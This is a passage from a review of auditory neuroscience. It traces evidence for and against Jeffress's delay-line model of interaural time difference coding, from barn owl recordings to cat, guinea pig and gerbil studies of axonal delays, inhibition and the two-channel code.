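Owls also use differences in sound level between their ears. With the ear-canal speakers, turns in response to the same ITD varied by up to 15 degrees in either direction, while with real sources the error was usually under 1.5 degrees. The speakers' equal loudness in both ears may have made the task harder, since a real source off to one side seldom produces it. Level differences mainly indicate height, so an owl whose facial ruff the experimenters had removed could still find a sound's horizontal direction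 quite well but always aimed at the same height. Level differences also explain the errors owls make with one ear plugged. The right ear is more sensitive to high-frequency sounds from above and the left ear to those from below. An owl with its right ear plugged hears the sound as louder on the left, so it strikes too far to the left and too low, landing short of the target.

Moiseff and Konishi then used the same kind of speakers while recording from space-specific neurons in anaesthetized owls. Each neuron responded only to ITDs within a band 40 to 100 µs wide. Neurons with receptive fields straight ahead responded best to small ITDs, and those with fields to the side to larger ones. A 10 µs change in ITD, equivalent to a movement of about 3.6 degrees near the midline, could alter a neuron's response by as much as 75 per cent. Each neuron also responded best to a particular level difference,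 which stayed the same whether the sound was loud or soft. A space-specific neuron responds to one place because it requires both the ITD and the level difference that a sound from that place produces.

### Two separate pathways

Konishi now knew what the neurons at the end of the pathway required, and he worked backwards to find where each requirement came from. With Moiseff, Ted Sullivan and Terry Takahashi, he sampled every auditory area between the cochlear nuclei and the external nucleus. Anatomy and recordings both indicated two pathways, one for time and one for level. They separate at the first station in the brain and rejoin only in the midbrain.

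| Nucleus | What its neurons signal |
|---|---|
| Nucleus magnocellularis | Timing at one ear |
| Nucleus laminaris | ITD, within one frequency band |
| Nucleus angularis | Level at one ear |
| VLVp, in the lateral lemniscus | Level difference between the ears |
| Lateral shell of the inferior colliculus | ITD and level difference together, within one frequency band |
| External nucleus of the inferior colliculus | ITD and level difference together, across many frequencies |

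The separation might reduce the problem that loudness causes for Jeffress's scheme, if loudness has little effect on when neurons in the timing pathway fire. Konishi's group studied the problem in the 1990s, and a 1996 paper by José Luis Peña and colleagues examines how well coincidence detection in the nucleus laminaris tolerates changes in sound intensity.

The level pathway also produces a map, but without using delays. Geoffrey Manley, Christine Köppl and later Ralph Adolphs worked out how. Signals from the right ear excite neurons in the left VLVp. Signals from the left ear excite the right VLVp, which inhibits the left VLVp. The firing of neurons in the left VLVp therefore reflects how much louder the sound is at the right ear than at the left. The strength of the inhibition changes steadily across the nucleus, so neurons in different places respond to different level differences. Since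 an orderly map can form this way, a map alone is not evidence of delay lines, and that evidence had to come from the nucleus laminaris.

### The circuit in the nucleus laminaris

The nucleus laminaris was hard to study because experimenters kept losing contact with single neurons. Sullivan and Konishi instead recorded evoked potentials, the combined electrical response of many cells and nerve fibres near the electrode. They found a map of ITDs in each frequency band and published it in 1986.

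The title of their paper refers to a map of interaural phase difference, which within a narrow frequency band is nearly the same as a map of interaural time difference. The result supported Jeffress's claim that neurons are arranged in order of best delay. It was weaker evidence about what produced the order, because an evoked potential combines the activity of the neurons with that of the axons that reach them.

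Catherine Carr and Konishi later managed to record from single neurons in the nucleus laminaris. The recordings confirmed the maps, and Carr and Konishi combined them with the anatomy to describe the circuit in papers published in 1988 and 1990. Axons from the nucleus magnocellularis serve as the delay lines, and the neurons of the nucleus laminaris serve as the coincidence detectors.

The circuit works much as Jeffress proposed. Axons from the nucleus magnocellularis on each side run into the nucleus laminaris and reach each neuron along the way later than the one before, so which neuron fires most depends on the interaural time difference (ITD).

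This result supports three of Jeffress's claims: coincidence detection, delays that come from axons, and the map. Konishi writes only that the circuits resemble the 1948 model. Stronger support comes from McAlpine and Grothe, who reject the model for mammals but treat the orderly arrangement of axonal delays in the owl as demonstrated. The University of St Andrews is a little more cautious, describing strong evidence that "something like this" operates in birds. Axons may not have been the only candidate source of the delays, since Konishi's group published a 2001 paper on both cochlear and neural delays in owls.

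The circuit depends on very precise timing. A single impulse lasts about as long as seven cycles of a 7 kHz tone, yet the neurons have to signal the sound's position within each cycle. Ackerman reports that the owl's cochlea passes on the timing of a sound to within 20 µs, which Köppl told her is better than in any other animal tested.

Jeffress's remaining claim about the neurons, that their best delays fill the physiological range in every frequency band, is harder to assess in the owl. The owl's head produces ITDs that span 500 µs, but a cycle at 5 kHz lasts only 200 µs. A row of neurons whose best delays span 200 µs therefore covers every phase difference that a 5 kHz tone can have, and a longer row would only repeat them. In a mammal's 500 Hz band, a row that covered the whole physiological range would cover only part of a cycle. The owl's high-frequency neurons can therefore achieve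 the purpose of Jeffress's claim even if their best delays don't fill the 500 µs range.

The midbrain map suggests that the owl does not treat all interaural time differences (ITDs) equally. Most of the map represents the space in front of the owl. The map extends to about 60 degrees on either side, which at 2.8 µs per degree is an ITD of roughly 170 µs.

### How the owl removes phantom sources

Neurons in the nucleus laminaris can't distinguish a real source from a phantom, because each responds to only one frequency band. Knudsen found the same ambiguity in midbrain neurons that he calls complex-field neurons. Each has several receptive fields, separated by areas from which sound has little effect or suppresses the neuron's firing. The fields lay where he calculated they should if each neuron responded to one phase difference at one frequency. Owls confuse these same directions when they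 hear a pure tone.

Konishi places the solution in the last step of the pathway. Neurons in the lateral shell still each respond to one frequency band. A neuron in the external nucleus receives signals from many bands, so it can add up their activity at a single best delay.

The cosine formula for a coincidence detector shows roughly how much this helps. The table applies it to an idealized neuron with equal input from seven bands, spanning the frequencies at which owls locate sounds well. It compares a sound at the neuron's best delay with one whose ITD is 143 µs away, or one cycle at 7 kHz.

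| Frequency band (kHz) | Input from a sound at the best delay (% of maximum) | Input from a sound 143 µs away (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 5 |
| 4 | 100 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 39 |
| 6 | 100 | 81 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 81 |
| 9 | 100 | 39 |
| Average | 100 | 50 |

A neuron that responded only to the 7 kHz band could not distinguish the two sounds. Averaging all seven bands cuts the response to the wrong one by half. Most of the improvement comes from the lowest frequencies. Bands near 7 kHz help little because their cycles are almost the same length. This fits Kettler and colleagues' finding that owls needed a bandwidth of more than 3 kHz to choose the true source reliably.

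Half the maximum is still a substantial response, so adding up the bands would not by itself produce the single, sharply bounded fields that Knudsen recorded. Another process must remove the remaining response. This is most likely inhibition, because sounds from outside a space-specific neuron's field suppress its firing.

This stage also provides the best support from the owl for Jeffress's claim about how the brain reads the circuit. To combine the right inputs, the external nucleus must receive separate input from neurons with different best delays. If the brain added up all the activity on each side, it would lose the differences between neurons that reveal a phantom. The wiring of the midbrain therefore keeps the information in the form that a place code requires. This wiring doesn't establish that the owl judges direction from the most active neurons, which McAlpine and Grothe describe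 as a general assumption.

### Multiplying time by level

A space-specific neuron needs both the right ITD and the right level difference to fire. To find out how it combines them, Konishi suggested that Peña record from inside the neurons. An electrode outside a cell detects only its impulses, but one inside also detects postsynaptic potentials, the smaller voltage changes that inputs cause whether or not the cell fires.

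The simplest possibility is that the neuron adds the two signals. Let *T* be the input due to timing and *L* the input due to level, each with a maximum of 1. Suppose that a sound has exactly the right ITD but a badly wrong level difference, so that *T* = 1 and *L* = 0.1. Addition gives

1 + 0.1 = 1.1,

or 55 per cent of the maximum of 2. Multiplication gives

1 × 0.1 = 0.1,

or 10 per cent of the maximum of 1.

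A neuron that added the two inputs would have a cross-shaped receptive field, because it would respond fairly well to any sound at either the right horizontal direction or the right height. A neuron that multiplied them would respond strongly only where the arms of the cross meet. A neuron that added its inputs could also lose the arms if it fired only when the total passed a threshold. But if a louder sound increased both inputs, the arms would reappear, and Knudsen had found that loudness hardly changed the shape of the fields.

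Recording inside the cell can distinguish addition from multiplication before any threshold takes effect. An experimenter measures how the voltage varies with ITD, then repeats the measurement at other level differences. Changing the level difference shifts the whole curve up or down by the same amount at every ITD if the inputs add, but makes the curve proportionally taller or flatter if they multiply.

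Konishi casually showed Peña's data to Partha Mitra, a physicist, who said that multiplication would account for them. Peña and Konishi confirmed this mathematically with Fabrizio Gabbiani's help and published the result in *Science* in 2001. In this last step the recordings came before the theory, whereas the theory of the timing circuit had come before the recordings.

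## 1966 to 1999: the search for the same circuit in dogs and cats

Physiologists recorded ITD-sensitive neurons in cats and dogs about 20 years before Carr and Konishi described the owl's delay lines. But until the 1990s, nobody looked directly in a mammal's timing nucleus for the delay lines or map that Jeffress had proposed. Even then, the evidence came from one set of recordings and two studies of axons.

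### The first neurons sensitive to ITD

In 1966 Jerzy Rose and his colleagues reported recordings from the cat's inferior colliculus. As they varied the ITD of a tone, the firing of some neurons rose and fell once per cycle.

Rose's group also compared a neuron's curves for tones of different frequencies, which can show whether its internal delay is a fixed time or a fixed fraction of a cycle. Suppose signals from one ear arrive 200 µs late because they have further to travel. The neuron should then respond best to an ITD of 200 µs at every frequency. If the delay were a tenth of a cycle instead, the best ITD would be 250 µs at 400 Hz and 125 µs at 800 Hz. In some neurons the curves lined up at a single ITD, which the group called the characteristic delay. Any fixed delay on one side would produce this result, whether or not it came from a delay line.

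Neurons in the inferior colliculus might only pass on a comparison made earlier in the auditory pathway. *Binaural interaction in the superior olivary complex of the cat* (1968) examined the medial superior olive, where timing signals from the two ears first meet. The experiments used binaural beats, in which the two ears hear tones of slightly different frequencies, as with Rayleigh's mistuned forks. With tones of 500 and 501 Hz, for example, the phase difference passes through a full cycle every second. But the experiments recorded field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many cells, so they couldn't show what any single neuron was doing.

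Goldberg and Brown (1969), in *Response of binaural neurons of dog superior olivary complex*, studied single neurons in the group of nuclei that includes the medial superior olive. They played tones to each ear alone and recorded when in the tone's cycle the neuron fired. If the neuron is a coincidence detector, these two measurements predict its best delay. Suppose it fires 700 µs into each cycle when only the left ear hears the tone, and 900 µs in when only the right ear does. Signals from the right ear take 200 µs longer to arrive, so the neuron should fire most when the sound reaches the right ear 200 µs before the left. The dogs' neurons behaved much as predicted. Joris and Yin accept the result as a demonstration of coincidence detection for tones, and later recordings in cats extended it to other sounds.

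A coincidence detector can't simply add up its inputs, because two impulses from the same ear would then make it fire as readily as one from each. Carr and MacLeod describe how the neurons avoid this. Signals from the two ears arrive on separate dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. Near the cell body, potassium channels open after a small rise in voltage and let current leak out. When inputs from both ears arrive together, the voltage rises quickly enough to trigger an impulse before the leak becomes large. A late input reaches a cell that is already leaking current. At the worst ITDs, these neurons fire less than they do for sound in one ear, which simple addition can't explain.

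Researchers can use noise to test whether a neuron compares the signals from the two ears. Joris and Yin describe a midbrain neuron with a best frequency of 430 Hz that fired most when identical noise reached the opposite ear 300 µs earlier. When the two ears heard unrelated noise, changing the ITD had no effect on the neuron's response. When the noise at one ear was inverted, the peaks and troughs in the response swapped places. A device that calculates the cross-correlation of the two signals would respond the same way.

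### Why most recordings came from the midbrain

The potassium channels that sharpen timing probably also make the medial superior olive difficult to record from. An input changes the cell's voltage by roughly the current multiplied by the cell's resistance. The time constant, which measures how long the change takes, is the resistance multiplied by the cell's capacitance, its ability to store charge. Open channels lower the resistance, so the voltage changes become smaller and faster. Carr and MacLeod give a time constant of 0.3 to 1.5 milliseconds for coincidence detectors of this kind. According to Joris and Yin, the channels also electrically isolate the cell body and dendrites from the axon. An electrode beside the cell body may therefore pick up very little when the axon fires.

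Most physiologists recorded instead from the inferior colliculus. They could record from many more neurons there, but the curves they measured were not necessarily those of the original coincidence detectors, because sensitivity to ITD sharpens at later stages of the pathway. These recordings were even less help in looking for Jeffress's map, because the best delay of a neuron in the inferior colliculus doesn't show which part of the medial superior olive its input came from.

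Recordings at both stages did show that most neurons prefer sounds from the opposite side. In the cat, best delays lie mainly between 0 and 400 µs, with the opposite ear leading. A source on the far right therefore excites neurons on the left side of the brain whose best delays are near 400 µs, while a source straight ahead excites neurons on both sides whose best delays are near zero. Together, the two sides cover the whole range of directions.

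This preference has an anatomical explanation. The medial superior olive lies to one side of the midline, so signals from the opposite ear have further to travel. In the cat, the extra distance averages about 6.6 mm, which adds an estimated 290 µs. But to produce a map, the distance has to vary from one neuron to the next, because the same extra distance for every neuron would give them all the same best delay.

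### Best delay and position in the cat

In 1990 Tom Yin and J. K. Chan published recordings from single neurons in the cat's medial superior olive. The nucleus is a sheet of cells, 3 to 4 mm long from front to back, with low best frequencies near the top and high ones near the bottom. If it works as Jeffress proposed, best delay should change from front to back.

Yin and Chan found such a gradient, with small best delays at the front of the nucleus and larger ones towards the back. The trend had considerable scatter, so a neuron's position only roughly predicted its best delay. Errors in locating the neurons could have caused some of the scatter. In 2003 a small study that recorded from clusters of neurons concluded that any map in the nucleus was coarse at best. When Joris and Yin reviewed the field in 2007, only the 1990 recordings had tested for a gradient in single neurons of the medial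 superior olive.

To find out whether axons caused the delays, anatomists had to follow individual axons into the nucleus and measure their branches.

### Following single axons

In *Projections of physiologically characterized spherical bushy cell axons from the cochlear nucleus*, Smith, Joris and Yin (1993) put a fine electrode into a single axon in an anaesthetized cat and played tones to find the axon's best frequency and which ear drove it. They then injected a tracer, which spread through the axon's branches, and reconstructed the branches from thin slices of the brain.

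The axons came from spherical bushy cells, neurons in the cochlear nucleus that receive their main input from the auditory nerve. Axons with best frequencies below 1 kHz showed the tighter phase locking that Jeffress's circuit would need. Most sent branches to the medial superior olive on both sides of the brain.

On the side opposite the ear, the branches formed a delay line running from front to back. Smith and colleagues noted that its direction matched Yin and Chan's gradient, because longer branches ran to the back of the nucleus, where best delays were larger. They found no such arrangement on the same side as the ear. This differed from Jeffress's drawing, but a gradient on one side is enough for the circuit to work.

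Beckius and colleagues (1999), in *Axons from anteroventral cochlear nucleus that terminate in medial superior olive*, instead injected small amounts of tracer into the cochlear nucleus and measured the length of individual axons to each ending. This method filled the axons more completely, but without recordings they did not know each axon's best frequency.

On the opposite side, some axons again had short branches at the front of the nucleus and longer ones towards the back. On the same side, some had a shallower gradient in the reverse direction. Other axons on both sides ended in an area only about the size of one neuron's dendrites, so they could not act as delay lines along the nucleus.

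The reverse gradient matters because it widens the range of internal delays. If signals from the opposite ear arrive 50 µs later for each millimetre towards the back, and signals from the near ear arrive 20 µs earlier, the internal delay grows by

50 − (−20) = 70 µs per millimetre.

If the travel times from both ears grew towards the back, they would partly cancel. Later measurements of the 1993 axons showed this problem in three of the seven traced on the same side as the ear, whose branches lengthened in the same direction as those from the opposite ear. The other four had the helpful reverse gradient.

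Beckius and colleagues concluded that the brain computes ITDs from gradients of axon length on both sides. This conclusion went beyond their measurements, because they had shown that some axons have the right shape for delay lines but had not recorded impulses arriving progressively later at successive neurons.

Another problem is that many axons cover only part of the nucleus, so a complete row of neurons would need several axons, each starting with the right delay where the last one left off. Even an axon with perfectly graded branches would disrupt the map if its main trunk were too long. Beckius and colleagues recognized this and suggested that other factors might compensate for differences between axons. The 1993 study couldn't settle the matter because most of its axons came from different cats.

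### Delays too short for some neurons

Anatomists can estimate an axon's delay from its length and thickness, because thicker axons conduct impulses faster. A common rule for axons with an insulating myelin sheath is about 9 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter. The branches in the 1993 study averaged 1.8 µm across, which gives about 16 metres per second. The thicker parts conduct faster, and measurements across whole axons suggest that the signal sweeps through the endings on the opposite side at about 19 metres per second. At that speed, an extra millimetre takes

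0.001 m ÷ 19 m/s ≈ 53 µs.

The axons from the opposite ear could therefore create delays spanning roughly 185 µs over a nucleus 3.5 mm long. Each side of the brain needs to cover 300 to 400 µs to account for the cat's physiological range. If the axons from the ear on the same side had an equally steep gradient in the reverse direction, that span would double to about 370 µs, which would be enough, but many of them have no such gradient.

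The largest best delays are harder to explain because they reach about 1 millisecond. Even with steep gradients on both sides, a spread of 370 µs centred on the average difference of 290 µs would cover only about 105 to 475 µs. Joris and Yin also consider the estimated axonal delays too small to account for these neurons.

The estimates are rough because a small error in an axon's measured thickness changes its calculated speed. But an error that affected all the axons equally would not solve the problem. If impulses travelled at half the estimated speed, the range would become about 210 to 950 µs, which would nearly reach the largest best delays but leave out the small ones that Yin and Chan found at the front of the nucleus.

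Axons carrying very low frequencies may have longer delay lines, since neurons with low best frequencies have the largest best delays. Only two of the axons in the 1993 study had best frequencies below 1 kHz, though the few available examples gave no sign of longer delays. Carr and MacLeod cite newer reconstructions, reported in 2010, which suggest that path length cannot account for the distribution of best delays in the cat.

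### How much of the model had support by 1999

Of Jeffress's five claims, coincidence detection had by far the best support in mammals. Experimenters had found it in dogs and cats, with several kinds of sound, and could predict a neuron's best delay from its responses to sound in each ear alone. The evidence for axonal delay lines was suggestive. Two groups using different methods had found graded axon branches from the opposite ear, but researchers still had to infer a neuron's best delay from an axon's shape.

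The evidence for a map was weaker, since it depended mainly on one set of recordings with a lot of scatter. Joris and Yin judged in 2007 that the available evidence largely supported Jeffress but was weakest for the map. Yin had worked on both the 1990 recordings and the 1993 axon study, so he had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

The cat recordings seemed to support the claim that best delays fill the physiological range, but pooling neurons from different frequency bands could hide a band that did not fill it. Suppose neurons tuned to 500 Hz had best delays from 0 to 400 µs, while those tuned to 2 kHz had best delays only up to 200 µs. The pooled delays would appear to fill the range, even though the 2 kHz neurons covered only half of it. Guinea pig recordings soon made this a central issue.

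Nobody had directly tested in a mammal whether the brain uses a place code, reading direction from which neurons are most active. Lesion experiments provided only indirect evidence. A 1974 study found that cutting the connection between the two inferior colliculi had little effect on cats' ability to locate sounds. Damage to one inferior colliculus mainly impairs localization of sounds on the opposite side. Joris and Yin count both findings as evidence against the idea that the brain has to compare activity on its two sides. But one side could locate sounds in the opposite half of space without a place code, for instance from the overall strength of its neurons' response.

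## 2001 to 2007: guinea pig and gerbil recordings that did not fit

Results that were hard to reconcile with the Jeffress model had appeared decades before they received much attention. *Precise Temporal Processing in the Gerbil Auditory Brainstem* (Brand, 2003) describes R. D. Stillman's 1971 study of the kangaroo rat's midbrain. Nearly all the neurons fired most when the sound reached the opposite ear first. Most had best delays above 100 µs, about the largest ITD that a kangaroo rat's head can produce. Stillman also noticed that firing changed most steeply at ITDs near zero. By the 1990s physiologists knew that mammals with quite different head sizes had similar best delays. If best delays exist to match the directions of sounds, an animal with a smaller head should need shorter ones.

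### Best delay falls as best frequency rises

In 2001, David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer published the first direct test of the common assumption that every frequency band contains the same range of best delays, using recordings from the guinea pig's inferior colliculus. Finding the range in each band requires many neurons, so they pooled three years of recordings from 133 anaesthetized animals, which gave them 520 neurons with best frequencies below 2 kHz. They measured each neuron's best delay with bursts of noise.

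Of the 520 neurons, 432 fired most when the opposite ear led, and 31 when the ear on their own side led. The other 57 had no clear peak but fired less at one particular ITD, and probably received their input from the lateral superior olive, the nucleus that compares sound levels. Most peaks lay between 150 and 300 µs, and few were close to zero. McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer took the guinea pig's physiological range to be about 150 µs to either side, so by that figure most of the neurons responded best to ITDs that the animal would never hear.

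Best delays also shortened steadily as best frequency rose. Measured as a fraction of a cycle, the average best delay was about the same in every band. McAlpine and Grothe put it at 45 degrees of phase, or one eighth of a cycle, which is 500 µs at 250 Hz, 250 µs at 500 Hz and 125 µs at 1 kHz. The spread of best delays shrank in the same way, becoming much narrower in the high-frequency bands, and Jeffress's model predicts neither trend.

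The peaks moved with frequency, but the steepest part of each neuron's curve stayed near the midline. In 346 of the 432 neurons, the side of the peak facing zero was steeper than the side facing away. Above 400 Hz, moving the sound away from straight ahead changed a typical neuron's firing by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for each microsecond of ITD, whatever its best frequency. The cosine formula gives a similar figure. For a 500 Hz neuron with a best delay of one eighth of a cycle, the slope at zero ITD is

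π × 500 × sin 45° ≈ 1,110 times the maximum rate per second,

or 0.11 per cent per microsecond. A neuron with a best delay of zero has no slope there at all, because a sound straight ahead falls exactly on its peak.

Most mammals, including people, judge direction most accurately near the midline. If the brain reads direction from peaks, it should have many neurons with peaks near zero, but the guinea pigs had few. Their neurons were well placed for reading direction from slopes instead.

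### The two-channel code

McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer proposed that the guinea pig works out a sound's direction from the total activity on each side of its brain, an idea they traced to Békésy and van Bergeijk. In this two-channel code, each side acts as one broadly tuned channel that responds more strongly as a sound moves towards the opposite ear.

A gerbil's head produces ITDs of at most 120 µs. If every neuron tuned to 500 Hz had a best delay of one eighth of a cycle, the peak would be at 250 µs, more than twice that maximum. The table shows activity on the two sides of the brain, calculated with the cosine formula.

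| Sound source | ITD | Left side (% of maximum) | Right side (% of maximum) | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far right | 120 µs, right ear leading | 96 | 70 | 26 |
| Partly right | 60 µs, right ear leading | 91 | 78 | 13 |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Far left | 120 µs, left ear leading | 70 | 96 | −26 |

If the same neurons had best delays of zero, their firing would vary by less than 4 per cent, and a sound on the left would produce the same rate as one on the right. Moving the peak out of range therefore gives the gerbil a much larger signal that also distinguishes left from right.

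The difference between the two sides has a simple form. Let *d* be the best delay, and count the ITD as positive when the right ear leads. As a fraction of the maximum rate,

left − right = sin(2π*fd*) × sin(2π*f* × ITD).

The first factor is a constant for any one band. The second rises steadily as the sound moves to the side, until the ITD reaches a quarter of a cycle. At 500 Hz that is 500 µs, so the comparison would work across a gerbil's whole ITD range and well beyond it.

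The 2001 paper left open how the brain would read direction from this activity. Total activity on one side would vary with loudness as well as direction. To separate the two, the brain could compare the two sides, as in van Bergeijk's scheme, or compare ITD-sensitive neurons with neurons on the same side that respond to only one ear. Low-frequency sounds are about equally loud at both ears wherever they come from, so the activity of the one-ear neurons would vary with loudness but not with direction. The second method doesn't require a comparison across the brain, which matters for some of the later objections.

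The paper kept more of Jeffress's model than its conclusion might suggest. It treated medial superior olive neurons as coincidence detectors and did not question internal delays. If those delays arise in the axons, they must be arranged by frequency, with longer delays in the low-frequency part of the nucleus.

### How large is a guinea pig's range?

The claim that most peaks lie outside the physiological range depends on setting the limit of that range at 150 µs. Harper and colleagues, including McAlpine, use a limit of 245 to 330 µs for the guinea pig, depending on frequency, based on measurements published in 2003. Many peaks between 150 and 300 µs would then lie inside the range.

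The next table shows how this figure affects the best frequency below which the peak would fall outside each animal's range. It assumes a best delay of exactly one eighth of a cycle.

| Animal | Largest ITD (µs) | Peak outside the range below (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,040 |
| Guinea pig, 2001 figure | 150 | 830 |
| Guinea pig, later figure | 245–330 | 380–510 |
| Cat | 250–325 | 380–500 |
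| Macaque | 470–575 | 220–270 |
| Human | 690 | 180 |

With the later figure, the claim holds for guinea pigs only at the lowest frequencies. Harper and colleagues found that 69 of 94 neurons tuned below 369 Hz still had best delays outside the range. Above about 500 Hz, most best delays lay inside it, in two groups, one on each side of the midline.

The later figure also helps explain why guinea pigs and cats have similar best delays, which Joris and Yin call surprising given the guinea pig's much smaller range. If both animals have ranges of roughly 250 to 330 µs, their best delays should be similar. The kangaroo rat remains odd, and so does the gerbil, for which Harper and colleagues use the same 120 µs range as the physiologists who recorded from it.

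The main finding of 2001 still holds, because the link between best delay and best frequency doesn't depend on the size of the head. The two-channel code also doesn't need peaks outside the range of ITDs the animal hears. By the formula for the difference between the two sides, a 500 Hz band would still give an unambiguous answer at 330 µs. But there is less support for the argument that the peaks cannot signal direction because the animal never hears the ITDs they represent.

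The argument is even weaker for people. McAlpine and Grothe write that even in people, one eighth of a cycle is close to or beyond the physiological range for a significant proportion of the relevant frequencies. But people use ITDs up to about 1.4 kHz, and a peak at one eighth of a cycle would be out of range only below 180 Hz. At 500 Hz it would be at 250 µs, just over a third of the limit.

### Blocking inhibition in gerbils

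Recordings from the guinea pig's midbrain could not show what produced the delays. To find out, physiologists had to record from the medial superior olive itself and manipulate it. A group that included Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe and McAlpine did so in the Mongolian gerbil, a small rodent that hears low frequencies well. Physics Today's *Inhibition in the Brain Plays a Key Role in Sound Localization* (2002) likens recording there to isolating one voice in a choir singing in unison, because neighbouring neurons all fire in step with the sound.

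Brand's thesis reports 22 neurons that both ears could excite, with best frequencies from 500 to 1,300 Hz. All 22 had their peaks outside the physiological range or at its edge, with the opposite ear leading. The 18 neurons that responded to the timing of pure tones had an average best delay of 0.12 of a cycle, almost the same as in guinea pigs. These neurons were at or near the place where signals from the two ears first meet, so later processing in the midbrain could not have created the pattern.

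The experiment that attracted most attention concerned inhibition. The medial superior olive receives excitatory signals from both ears, which make its neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory signals, which make them less likely to fire and use the transmitter glycine. Anatomists had known about the inhibitory signals for years, but most accounts of ITD gave them little role. The experimenters used a small electric current to release strychnine, which blocks glycine's receptors, from a pipette beside the neuron they were recording.

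They managed to block inhibition with the drug in five neurons that were sensitive to ITD. All five then fired more, and their best delays moved towards zero. The average best delay fell from 0.148 of a cycle to 0.021, which at 500 Hz would be a fall from about 300 µs to 40 µs. In one neuron it fell from 170 to 50 µs, well inside the range of ITDs that a gerbil can hear. Before the drug, changing the ITD within that range produced 83 per cent of the neuron's full variation in firing. With inhibition blocked, it produced only 21 per cent, and the same firing rate could correspond to two different directions.

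Constant inhibition that only lowered the neuron's firing could not explain this, because the effect was stronger when the near ear led than when the opposite ear did. Brand argues that inhibition from the opposite ear arrives just before excitation from that ear. The inhibition would cancel the first part of the excitation, so the rest would peak later, as if the signal had travelled along a longer axon. The neuron would then fire most when sound reached the opposite ear first.

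Inhibition can arrive before excitation despite crossing an extra synapse, because its axons are thicker and conduct faster, and that synapse is one of the largest and quickest in the brain. One neuron provided direct evidence of this. When each ear received a very short sound, the sound at the opposite ear suppressed the neuron's response to the near ear even when the near ear's sound came first. Some signal from the opposite ear must therefore have reached the neuron before that ear's excitation did. A computer model reproduced the shift that strychnine caused, with inhibition leading by 200 µs and no difference in delay between the excitatory signals from the two ears.

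Brand, Behrend and colleagues (2002), in *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding*, called this inhibition a critical part of the mechanism. A year later, McAlpine and Grothe suggested that it might be the only thing that sets a neuron's best delay, since without it the difference in axonal delay was effectively zero. On their account, differences in axon length are random and scattered around zero, and inhibition shifts all the delays to one side. They concluded that Jeffress had been wrong about both where the delays come from in mammals and how the mammalian brain reads them.

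Five neurons are a small sample for such a broad claim. Tom Yin, whose cat recordings had given Jeffress's model its best support in mammals, told Physics Today that the findings "throw a monkey wrench into the Jeffress model". Shigeyuki Kuwada pointed out that in most other mammals, particularly those with larger heads, the peaks do lie within the physiological range. McAlpine answered that most of those studies had not checked how best delay varied with best frequency, which is a fair but limited reply. Brand notes that a best delay of 400 µs, well outside a gerbil's range, would be inside a cat's by the estimate she uses, so the same neurons could appear to support Jeffress's model in a cat and contradict it in a gerbil.

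Researchers could also accept the result and keep a map. Douglas Fitzpatrick and his colleagues had shown in a model that inhibition could make neurons sensitive to large ITDs even when the available delay lines were short. Inhibition would then help to build Jeffress's array instead of replacing it.

### Joris and Yin's reply on inhibition

In 2007 Joris and Yin argued that the published gerbil results did not support the conclusion, at least for sustained sounds. Their argument depends on the difference between the start of a sound and the rest of it.

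If a neuron compares only the continuing waves of a steady 1 kHz tone, its curve should repeat every 1,000 µs, with all the peaks the same height. If it responds only to the start of the tone, the curve should have a single peak, because the start happens once. If it responds to both, the curve should have a tall central peak with smaller ones on either side.

If inhibition supplies the internal delay for the continuing tone, blocking inhibition should move every peak by the same amount. Joris and Yin looked at the one neuron whose curves had been published individually. It had a tall central peak and smaller side peaks, and strychnine moved only the central one. They concluded that inhibition had affected how the neuron responded to the start of the sound. People rely mainly on the continuing wave to locate low-frequency sounds, so inhibition would be much less important if they were right.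 No one could judge the other four neurons from the published data.

Another neuron in Brand's thesis fired in step with a tone. Blocking inhibition made it fire about 14 degrees earlier in each cycle, as expected if inhibition delays the response throughout the sound. But this was a single neuron, and 14 degrees is only 0.04 of a cycle, about a third of the average shift in best delay. Grothe's group later used more neurons to study whether inhibition has this effect.

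Joris and Yin also doubted that inhibition could produce enough delay. In the computer model, inhibition shifted a 500 Hz neuron's best delay by about 200 µs, but best delays at that frequency span roughly 500 µs in guinea pigs and 1,000 µs in cats. Other modellers had criticized the simulated inhibition as faster and more precise than real inhibition, and with more realistic values the shift was smaller still. No one had explained why inhibition should produce longer delays in neurons tuned to lower frequencies.

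Axons have a similar problem, as Joris and Yin concede. Longer axons in the low-frequency part of the nucleus would explain the trend, but this assumption was added after the fact, and nobody had looked for such axons. It is harder to explain why best delays rarely exceed half a cycle of the neuron's best frequency. At 2 kHz, half a cycle is 250 µs. A neuron with an internal delay of 400 µs would have its main peak there and a second one at −100 µs, closer to the midline, but physiologists seldom see such neurons. An axon's length has no obvious connection with the frequency of the sound whose timing it carries, so some researchers looked for the source of the delays in the cochlea, where frequency and delay are linked.

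The inhibitory account still has supporters. In their part of *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (2025), Francesco De Santis and Alberto Antonietti gave inhibition from the opposite ear a central role in their model and described the existence of Jeffress's circuit in mammals as still debated.

### Objections to the two-channel code

Joris and Yin made two main arguments against the idea that the brain reads direction from the balance between its two sides, the first based on lesion studies. Cutting connections between the two sides does little harm to cats' ability to locate sounds. People whose corpus callosum, the main link between the halves of the cortex, is missing or was cut early in life also locate sounds about as well as others. Damage to one inferior colliculus mainly affects judgements of sounds on the opposite side, whereas losing one of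 two channels should upset judgements everywhere.

This evidence is not decisive, because each operation cuts one connection and leaves others in place, so the comparison could still happen elsewhere. McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer had anticipated the point about one-sided damage. The animals in that experiment heard noise that covered a wide range of frequencies, so they could have used differences in level and the filtering effects of the outer ear to make up for lost timing information. The objection would not apply to the version of the code that works within one side of the brain, which Joris and Yin themselves say would be more plausible.

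Their second argument, which they considered more serious, concerns interaural correlation, a measure of how alike the sounds at the two ears are. It is 1 for identical sounds and 0 for unrelated ones. People can hear a drop from 1 to about 0.994, and this sensitivity helps them detect faint sounds in noise. A theory of what these neurons do therefore has to explain more than how an animal locates one sound in a quiet room.

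To a first approximation, a neuron's firing rate is proportional to

1 + ρ cos(2π*f* × (ITD − best delay)),

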